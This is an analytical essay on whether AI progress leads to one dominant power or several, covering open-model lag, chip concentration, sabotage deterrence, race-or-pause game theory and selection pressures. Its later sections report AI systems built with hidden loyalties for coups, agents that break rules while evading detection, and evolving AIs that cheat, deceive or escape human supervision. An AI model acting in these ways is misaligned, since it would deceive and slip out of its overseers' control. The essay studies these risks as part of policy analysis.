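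The small size of the files also makes theft attractive. Someone who copied a leading model's weights would avoid the whole cost of training it. They would still need many chips to use it widely, and they might not know how to build its successor, so the stolen model would soon be out of date. To guard against theft, a laboratory has to vet its staff, limit who can reach the weights and keep important computers off the internet. These measures hinder researchers, who use the weights every day.

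### How far behind the followers are

Anyone with enough chips can use an open-weight model, so the lag between the best open and closed models is a convenient measure of diffusion. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag by finding when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

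The measured lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it falls. It was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and it has been growing since. Estimates made a few weeks apart can therefore differ even if nothing important has changed.

Averages over several models are steadier. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Mozilla's estimate, reported by Tom's Hardware, uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Two series of tests cover cybersecurity, one in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute and the other in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

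| Date | What the tests cover | Source | Lag of open models (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 6 to 10 |
| October 2025 | General capability | Epoch AI | 3 |
| January to May 2026 | General capability | Epoch AI | 4 |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
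| December 2026 | General capability | Raschka | 3 |

Followers' general lag behind the leaders has stayed at three or four months for over a year, but it has fallen over a longer period. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at almost 10 months for DeepSeek's V3 model in December 2024 and at 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. Much of that fall may have come from a single release, because Raschka finds that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was only 130 days behind. In cybersecurity, AISI measured a clear improvement by the followers, but Epoch AI's later figure is at the upper end of AISI's range.

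These figures probably understate how far the followers lag. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot train for. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, whereas Raschka's method gives 95 days. For practical work, half a year may be a better estimate of the lag than three months.

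The gap between the US and China is similar, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

A lag in months can also hide a difference in speed. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A follower that is three months behind by the first measure but improves half as fast as the leader did will need six months to reach that level. If everyone accelerated, a constant lag would produce a growing gap in ability, but there is little sign of this so far. On Epoch AI's index, the gap was about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 points in the first months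 of 2026.

### Chips and data centres

Computing hardware spreads much more slowly than software. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a November 2026 study of the Huawei site. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

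| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100 equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Electrical power for computing (megawatts) | 170 | 946 |
| Capital cost (billion dollars) | 6.4 | 35.8 |
| H100 equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| Cost per H100 equivalent (dollars) | 79,000 | 32,000 |

Huawei gets about 40 percent as much computing from each megawatt and each dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the world's largest data centre in August 2024, a Google site, had about 80,000 H100 equivalents. Horinger reached that size in August 2026, so by this measure Huawei is two years behind in data centres, while Chinese models are only months behind.

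China's main obstacle is a shortage of chips rather than electricity, as Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains. The fast memory that these chips need is especially scarce. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia also benefits from increasing returns of the kind Arthur described, because many developers have written and tested software for its chips. The software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them.

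Some hardware spreads despite US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that they rent about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and will rent 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Estimates of China's total are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at 2.8 million H100 equivalents in April 2026, including rented chips. For comparison, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

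AI hardware is highly concentrated by country but much less so by owner. Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China, according to Epoch AI. The sum of squared shares, a standard measure of concentration, is at least 0.53, about the same as if two countries had split everything sixty to forty. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of the computing power, but Google, the largest owner, has only about a quarter, and the sum of squares across owners is roughly 0.12.

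The companies that build the leading models have even smaller shares of the world's AI chips, because they rent most of the chips they use or share them with the rest of a large firm. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. Chip owners and users are often rivals. For example, SpaceX owns Colossus 2 and trains its own models there, but Anthropic also uses it.

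Models can spread while hardware stays concentrated because copying a file costs almost nothing, whereas a new chip industry takes many years to build. Hardware also determines how much work a country can do with a model. If every country had the same model, the United States, with seven times as many chips as China, could still run seven times as many copies, and so do seven times as much AI research or any other work the model is good at. As models spread faster, a country's strength in AI depends more on how many chips it has.

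### Whether customers stay with one provider

The feedback in Arthur's model is weaker for AI services than for telephones or social networks, because a chatbot user gains little from other people using the same one. Developers can also switch models easily through marketplaces such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to hundreds of them. According to Tom's Hardware, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, says companies decide task by task whether to pay for a closed model, so one company may use both open and closed models.

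Revenue is much more concentrated than use. Closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue from models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The usage and revenue figures cover different dates, so they are not directly comparable, but a large difference is plausible because closed models cost more and customers use them for more valuable work. OpenRouter may also not represent the whole market, because it attracts customers who like to switch models and most people who use Claude probably access it elsewhere. Beyond OpenRouter, Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

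The history of the market also suggests that customers are not locked in. OpenAI started the boom with ChatGPT in 2022, but Anthropic has been catching up in revenue. Much of Anthropic's growth came from new demand for coding agents, so its customers may have added a second provider without leaving the first. Either way, OpenAI reached the mass market first but now shares it with other companies. According to Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, there are four substantial providers of closed models, and many other companies offer open ones.

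Data from users could still concentrate the market. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories may pull ahead of open ones by continuously training their models on customers' reactions, which the developer of a downloaded model never sees. But all the closed laboratories would benefit from this, so it might put them ahead of the open ones without producing a single winner.

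The other is money, because companies with more revenue can rent more chips and build better models, even if every customer is free to leave. OpenAI has been increasing its computing power about fourfold a year, while the world's total has grown threefold. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's computing power now and both keep growing at that rate, they will have 40 percent in two and a half years and about 80 percent in five. By then they could grow no faster than the chip industry. The calculation is an illustration of how the market could become a duopoly, not a forecast.

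### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy slowly. They treat inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and getting those products adopted across society as separate stages. Faster invention does little to speed up the later stages, because people and organisations need time to change. Factory owners, for example, had to redesign their buildings and the work in them before they gained much from electricity. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, testing and regulation add delays.

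Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that many people can use AI without using it much. They cite a finding that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If adoption stays this slow, a lead of a few months matters little, because rivals will have copied the leader's model long before the leader's economy has changed enough to make it dominant.

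Evidence from 2026 counts against part of this view, because it shows that businesses can adopt AI quickly when it is useful enough. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, more than tripled in the first three months of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion a year by May. Even in 2025, Anthropic grew faster than any company of its size ever had, according to Epoch AI.

But demand grew fastest for coding and for work by AI agents. Software is an easy case for adoption because programmers can test the code and usually undo mistakes. Revenue of $45 billion is also only about 0.14 percent of American GDP, while yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is equal to about 3 percent. Investors have bet on widespread adoption, but these sales do not show that it has happened. So far the figures are consistent with AI quickly transforming a few occupations while most of the economy changes more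 slowly.

The argument is weakest for AI research. A laboratory that builds a new model can use it the same day, without buying it from anyone or waiting for a regulator, and much of its work is software. Epoch AI expects leading companies to gain more from this than their competitors in the next few years. Research could then accelerate inside one laboratory while hospitals and factories hardly change. That laboratory would have much better AI than its rivals but would struggle to turn this into economic or military power, because it would depend on organisations that adopt AI slowly.

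Slow adoption can also be uneven. Britain, the United States and Germany all had access to electricity at about the same time but rebuilt their factories at different speeds. In RAND's model, use and technology feed back into each other, so a country that reorganised its economy ten years before its rivals could pull ahead even if they had all downloaded the same AI models. Segal reports that the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to gain at least as much from spreading AI through their economies as from inventing it.

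## Whether rivals and governments would let one actor win

An actor can keep its lead despite copying and still not become dominant, because others will try to stop it. Other countries can form alliances against it, cut off its supplies, sabotage its data centres or attack it before it becomes too strong. Its own government can regulate it or take it over. The leader may also decide not to dominate everyone even if it could.

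### How rivals can stop a leader

Weaker states often respond to a strong one by building up their own forces or forming alliances until they match it, which international relations scholars call balancing. This works only while the rivals' combined strength exceeds the leader's. Suppose the leader has 40 units of power and its rivals have 60 between them. If the leader's power doubles every ten years and theirs stays the same, it will overtake all of them combined in almost six years. If it doubles every year, it will overtake them in seven months. Alliances often take longer than that to negotiate, and some countries may prefer to join the leader in return for access to its AI.

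A more drastic response is preventive war, an attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose a follower now gets 40 percent of what the two sides dispute, but expects only 5 percent once the leader has much better AI. If a war today would leave it with 20 percent on average, attacking is better than waiting. The leader could promise it 25 percent for ever to avoid a war, but nothing would stop the leader from breaking that promise once it was stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites work by the political scientist Robert Powell showing that such a shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and motives.

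Fast progress makes balancing harder and preventive war more tempting. During a slow shift in power, the follower can wait because it will still be able to attack next year, and the leader has to keep making concessions to prevent that. If the shift is sudden, the follower has only one chance to attack before the leader becomes too strong.

Rivals and governments can't respond to secret progress until they discover it, and by then they may have too little time. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* points out that the first foreign inspections of the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme came two years after a defector revealed it. An AI project might need to stall its rivals for only a few months.

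### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, only the United States had the most destructive weapon yet made, and it did not take over the world.

One reason is that the United States had few bombs. The table shows its stockpile according to Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*. Other counts are lower.

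| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bombs | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

The US armed forces thought they needed about 400 atomic bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and they lacked teams to assemble even the few they had, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). At the start of 1948, they had only 32 working aircraft that could carry the bombs and six qualified crews. In a practice raid on an Ohio air base a year later, two-thirds of the 303 simulated attacks missed by more than 2 kilometres. American planners also thought the Soviet army could overrun most of Europe in 45 days, so the Soviet Union could threaten Europe in return.

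But the shortage was partly a choice. The US Army shrank from 8.3 million people during the war to under a million by mid-1947, and the wartime assembly teams went back to civilian life. A government determined to exploit its monopoly would have kept those teams at work, so the small stockpile does not prove that domination was impossible.

Some people wanted to exploit the early US nuclear monopoly. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025). Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes a plan to create a singleton by building up the nuclear arsenal, then threatening an attack and carrying it out if necessary.

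A commenter in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* suggests that the United States held back because killing millions of people without a claim of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. President Truman's behaviour supports this. In 1948 he asked for a war plan without atomic bombs, partly because the American people might not permit their use "for aggressive purposes". Bostrom similarly explains in *Superintelligence* that the moral, economic, political and human toll of a nuclear war to conquer the world would have been too high.

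Others wanted to share control of the technology. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven such proposals between July 1944 and June 1946. The best known, the American Baruch Plan, would have put atomic energy under the control of an international agency, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. Each side would have had to rely on the other's promise about what it would do later, and the same problem can cause a preventive war.

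AI could give its owner a more usable advantage than the atomic bomb did. Unlike a bomb, AI can help to design better versions of itself, so the lead might grow. Software needs no assembly teams, and its owner can run it on every available chip at once. An AI-enabled attack might also disable an enemy's forces without killing millions of people, which would remove much of the moral objection to using it. However, recent leads in AI have lasted months rather than years, and China already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1945.

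### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the losers

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage from AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals by non-nuclear means, such as cyberattacks that wreck their infrastructure, but could not stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also prevent nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its AI had located every submarine and mobile launcher or built a nearly perfect missile defence. Only a strategic monopoly clearly gives the leader complete domination.

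Even if AI let the leader destroy 95 percent of a rival's 600 warheads, 30 would survive. Sam Winter-Levy, interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, argues that seeking dominance would still be a massive gamble. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that the political scientist James Fearon thinks rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A LawAI commentary concludes that nuclear deterrence is still the most important element of the race to AGI.

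History gives some support to this view. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, reject the claim that a state needs a superior nuclear arsenal to make other nuclear powers do what it wants. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. The next year, *NSC 68*, an American strategy paper, concluded that only overwhelming atomic superiority and command of the air might deter the Soviet Union from using its bombs in a war.

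Nuclear weapons protect a country much less against losing an economic contest than against invasion. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war if it is invaded, but the threat would hardly be credible if a rival's economy had merely doubled again. A country could therefore keep its independence for decades while its share of world output fell to 2 percent. Even without conquest, that would be closer to domination by one power than to a mixed outcome.

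### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to act before any one actor can win. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that is about to build superintelligence endangers other states whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. The other states therefore have a reason to disable the project, and a state that expects this has a reason not to start.

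A rival could escalate in steps, first spying on the developers, then secretly corrupting a training run, then openly launching cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling systems or power supply, and finally bombing it. Burying the data centre would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is already the default and requires no treaty, as long as states recognise the situation they are in.

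Critics doubt that this condition holds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if states already believe in it. A threat is unlikely to deter anyone if nobody has clearly made it, and in July 2026 *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still described the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy.

Each side also needs to be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre that is automating AI research may look much like one that answers customers' questions from outside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend inspections partly for this reason.

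Even successful sabotage mostly just delays its target. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and an attack sets it back a year. The follower is then five months ahead and becomes the next target. If both sides keep doing this, neither can pull far ahead, which preserves a multipolar world as long as nobody finds a defence and the attacks do not turn into a larger war. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

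Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether states would carry out such attacks. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and an obvious intelligence explosion might seem just as threatening. The most persuasive evidence would therefore come late, when the leading actor might already be too strong to stop. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could start a war sooner.

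### Whether a leader can promise restraint

The leader could also try to remove its rivals' motive for attacking it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. Other countries would have two reasons to doubt its promises. The gains from breaking them might become so large that any penalty agreed today would seem trivial, and the president's goals might change or a new president might have different ones.

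A government proves little by spending money to show good faith. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from not being attacked while it builds up its power, so it would spend the money too. A penalty that applies only if the government breaks its promise works better. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. If crushing its rivals were worth 100 to an aggressive government, it would still attack if the chips were worth 30, but not if they were worth 120, unless it could take them back by force.

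Partial reassurance might be enough while the danger is still uncertain. Suppose a rival sees an even chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, an even chance that the United States would then get it, and an even chance that the United States would use that advantage to crush the rival. The rival's risk of being crushed is 12.5 percent, and reassurance that halves the last probability lowers it to about 6 percent. If the rival is already sure of the first two conditions, the same reassurance lowers the risk only from 50 to 25 percent, which might still justify a war. Promises of restraint are therefore most likely to work early, before the leader seems close to success.

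### When rivals would rather pause than race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to analyze when two states would both choose to pause developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses to make its AI as safe as possible or races. A racer is more likely to win, but if it does, there is a 15 percent chance that humanity loses control of the AI. If humanity keeps control, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If humanity loses control, both states lose C.

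The table uses their formulas with W = 1 and low uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence (σ = 0.1). In the right-hand column, the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Evenly matched rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
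| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues call these four patterns Preemption (both race), Trust, Subversion (only the follower races) and Safe Harmony (both pause). When C is 1, losing control is as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory. For evenly matched rivals, a mutual pause is stable when C is above about 1.6, but a mutual race is also stable until C reaches about 8.9. Between those values, each side will pause only if it expects the other to pause. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 or doubling σ lowers the threshold for a stable mutual pause to about 0.8.

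In this model, one state eventually wins even when both pause, so a pause does not lead to a mixed outcome. If W is 1, the loser still gets nothing. The model shows when states would take the safer route, but it assumes that there will be a winner. It also has only two players, who choose once and cannot sabotage each other.

Governments' beliefs about the size of C and W are what matter in practice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert warnings and a declaration by 28 countries as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control. But Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies a W close to 1. They warn that an American attempt to win the race could end in defeat, war or the loss of human control.

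They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. Neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and China does not talk or act in public as if it were trying to get there first. If they are right, the United States could start the race by preparing for it, which would be an example of the self-fulfilling expectations Yudkowsky described in 2008.

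### Struggles for power inside the leading country

A country can win the international contest without settling who controls its AI. In the United States, private companies build the best models, but the government commands the army and can regulate the companies, buy their products or take them over. Patell and Guest note that the government has awarded AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. China might therefore respond to an American company's lead as if it were the government's, even if the company and the government were in conflict.

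If a government took over the leading laboratories, no company could dominate it, but merging the laboratories into one national project would also end the competition between them. Whoever controlled the government would then control the country's best AI.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals could defeat the attempt. AI could remove that obstacle by replacing these people. A head of state might order military robots built to obey no one else. A chief executive might have engineers build a hidden loyalty into AI that the army later uses. Or a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack their opponents and win over the public. They recommend that AI systems obey the law before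 any individual, that outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and that several groups have access to the strongest models.

One objection is that armies adopt new technology slowly and would not soon hand over most of their weapons to AI. That makes an early coup with robots unlikely, but it does little to prevent one that relies on hacking or persuasion. Another objection is that opponents of the coup would have AI too. This is a good objection today because several American companies have models of similar quality, but it would be much weaker if some of them merged or one pulled far ahead.

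Conspirators also have to trust one another. As Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence*, a group about to seize power has to worry that a smaller group of insiders will overthrow it. AI might lessen this problem by reducing the number of people a coup requires.

Existing laws may not help much, because lawmakers wrote them with human soldiers in mind. Patell and Guest give the example of a 2014 bill, never passed, that would have made American presidents consult Congress about significant armed conflicts. It defined these as combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week. A quick attack by machines might meet neither condition.

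Sabotage and nuclear deterrence could preserve several independent powers, but they do not prevent domestic coups. If a different small group seized control of each power, the world would be multipolar but ruled by very few people.

### Policies that widen or narrow the gaps

American export controls on AI chips widen the gap with China by worsening its chip shortage. They have little effect on the gaps between American companies, which all have access to the same suppliers. But the US government has relaxed the controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues see this as a sign that the United States has not consistently tried to win a race. If the government waits too long to tighten the controls again, they may have little effect, because they also encourage China to develop its own chips.

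China proposed export controls of its own in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would face restrictions on deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

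The draft would barely change China's position relative to the United States, since the strongest models are American. It could slow the spread of AI to countries that rely on Chinese technology, which would widen the gap between those countries and the two leaders. The effect would be much larger if China used the licences to stop new open-weight releases. American laboratories would then lose a source of free ideas, but they would also no longer face their cheapest competitors.

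In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring a laboratory that builds a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

If every laboratory in the world had to wait, the follower would stay as many months behind. But progress would accelerate more slowly, so each month of lag would matter less and the gap in ability would be smaller at any given date. If only American laboratories had to wait, Chinese ones could catch up. Three waits of 90 days add up to about nine months, longer than the average Chinese lag of seven. American laboratories would lose less than nine months of progress, though, because their researchers could keep working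 with older models.

The rules could also affect competition within the United States. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump's adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. This criticism is more plausible for the assessments and testing, which would cost small laboratories proportionally more, than for the waiting period, which would mainly slow the leading laboratory.

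## Whether competing powers stay different or become alike

If these obstacles kept any single actor from winning, several powers would survive, but they might become so alike that the world would have only one way of life. Competition can cause this because it rewards some ways of running a country, a company or an AI system more than others. Imitation and shared technology can also cause it.

### The selection argument

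Powers differ in how they use their resources, and some uses make a power grow faster. Slower powers then copy the faster ones or shrink. If this goes on long enough, the survivors look alike, even if nobody wanted the traits they share.

Suppose two powers start equal. One reinvests as much as it can and grows by 3 percent a year. The other gives its people more leisure and grows by 2 percent. After 100 years the second power has 27 percent of their combined output, and after 500 years it has less than 1 percent. If AI makes both grow ten times as fast, at 30 and 20 percent, the second power's share falls below 2 percent within 50 years. The second power can keep up only by giving up the extra leisure.

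Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that such competition could favour beings that do nothing but work. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition has pushed in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The spread of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over it. Assadi also describes a scenario from Hanson in which settlers spread through space, and those who use resources for anything except making more settlers gradually fall behind those who don't.

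*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how people could lose influence without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. Once AI can fill these roles, an organisation that keeps people in them has higher costs than its rivals. Each replacement looks sensible on its own, and a country that refuses falls behind. All the surviving powers might then neglect their own citizens while remaining rivals. How far this goes depends on whether people use their remaining votes and property to stop it early.

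*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the selection argument to AI systems themselves. The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated the three conditions that natural selection needs, none of which requires genes: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents will meet all three because users want different things from them, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers abandon products that perform badly.

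If copies are exact, a formula called the Price equation gives the change in the average value of a trait:

change in average trait = covariance of w and z / average w

Here z measures the trait and w is the number of copies each individual leaves. Hendrycks gives the example of some AI agents with the rule "don't break the law" and others with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose there are equal numbers of each, with z = 1 for the strict agents and z = 0 for the lax ones. The lax agents have more options, so over a year each one becomes 1.3 agents, while each strict one becomes 1.1. The covariance of z and w is −0.05 and the average w is 1.2, so the strict agents' share falls from 50 to about 46 percent in the first year, and to 3 percent after 20 years.

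Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for offering only a verbal argument where evolutionary biologists and economists would build a model. The Price equation doesn't fully answer this criticism, because it takes the numbers of copies as given. Someone still has to show that lax agents would spread faster. If customers sued companies whose agents broke the law, the 1.3 might fall to 1.0, and the strict agents would take over instead.

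Hendrycks's history of web browsers shows how rivals can survive by becoming alike. Microsoft's Internet Explorer once dominated, but it grew slow and incompatible with many websites, and users left for Google's Chrome. Microsoft still competes, but it builds its current browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so the market lost more designs than competitors.

### Who decides which AIs spread

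In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's three conditions but deny that this makes them selfish. Farmers have also selected animals, mostly for docility. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 percent of mammal mass, so docility can be a very successful trait. As long as people decide which AI systems to copy, they can favour obedient ones in the same way. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

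In April 2026 the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Their abstract, in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection happens in an open environment and human control erodes. In ecosystem scenarios, even very simple digital organisms reliably evolve to cheat and deceive. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replied with the domestication argument.

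The two sides mostly disagree about how long people will keep selecting AI systems the way breeders select animals, but the people doing the selecting also compete with each other. A company choosing an AI to answer its customers' questions has good reasons to pick an honest one. An army at war might pick whichever AI wins, and its enemies would then have to do the same. Although domestication keeps AI systems useful to their owners, competition may still push the owners to want the same things.

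Boudry and Friederich's other main objection has a similar limit. In most animals, traits pass from parents to offspring, so family lines stay separate. AI developers copy good ideas from one another and sometimes redesign a whole system at once. This makes the process less Darwinian, because a design can spread without its original lineage outgrowing the rest, and so weakens the argument that AI will become selfish. But copying also makes the lineages more alike, which strengthens the argument that rival AI systems will become similar.

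### What could keep powers different

Selection makes powers alike only if competition is strong, traits persist long enough for their effects to add up, and nobody enforces limits. It also matters whether all the powers are competing at the same thing.

In biology, selection has produced millions of species as well as many lookalikes, because a way of life often becomes less advantageous as it spreads. Suppose powers that specialise in chips grow 3 percentage points faster than powers that specialise in energy when chip makers are rare, and that this advantage falls by 4 points as the chip makers' share rises from 0 to 100 percent. The advantage disappears when chip makers reach 75 percent, and the mixture settles there. Hendrycks himself lists the benefits of variety, such as specialisation and protection against a single disease wiping out a crop, as reasons to expect many different AI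 agents. They are also reasons to doubt that the agents will end up identical. But separate niches preserve different jobs more reliably than different values, since chip makers and energy suppliers might both spend every spare dollar on growth.

Powers with wealth above subsistence have room to do things that don't help them compete. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make them richer. Those countries have survived anyway. If growth eventually stops while populations keep rising, income per person could fall back to subsistence, and such choices would become much harder to sustain. AI systems that can copy themselves could reach that point quickly.

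Rapid technological change also protects variety. An institution that suits today's technology may not suit tomorrow's, so competition has little time to spread it everywhere before conditions change. If technology stopped improving, this protection would end, and the same practices could stay favoured for as long as competition lasted.

A power that nobody can attack can ignore its competitors. Some people of the Andaman Islands still live as hunter-gatherers, because for most of history farmers could not reach them by sea. Distance in space could have a similar effect. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, calculates that representatives of the galaxies in our supercluster could exchange messages through a central congress only once every 110 million years. With so little contact, their inhabitants would probably develop different beliefs and values, even if the same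 people had settled every galaxy.

Rivals can also agree to limit competition. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did this without any outside authority. They restricted the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. Nobody gained by fishing harder than the others, because everyone got a turn at the best spots. A world government could impose similar limits on states. But shared rules can also make states more alike, even when none has outcompeted the others. Assadi notes that very different countries regulate human cloning in much the same way, and that Hanson expects national elites to merge gradually into one global elite.

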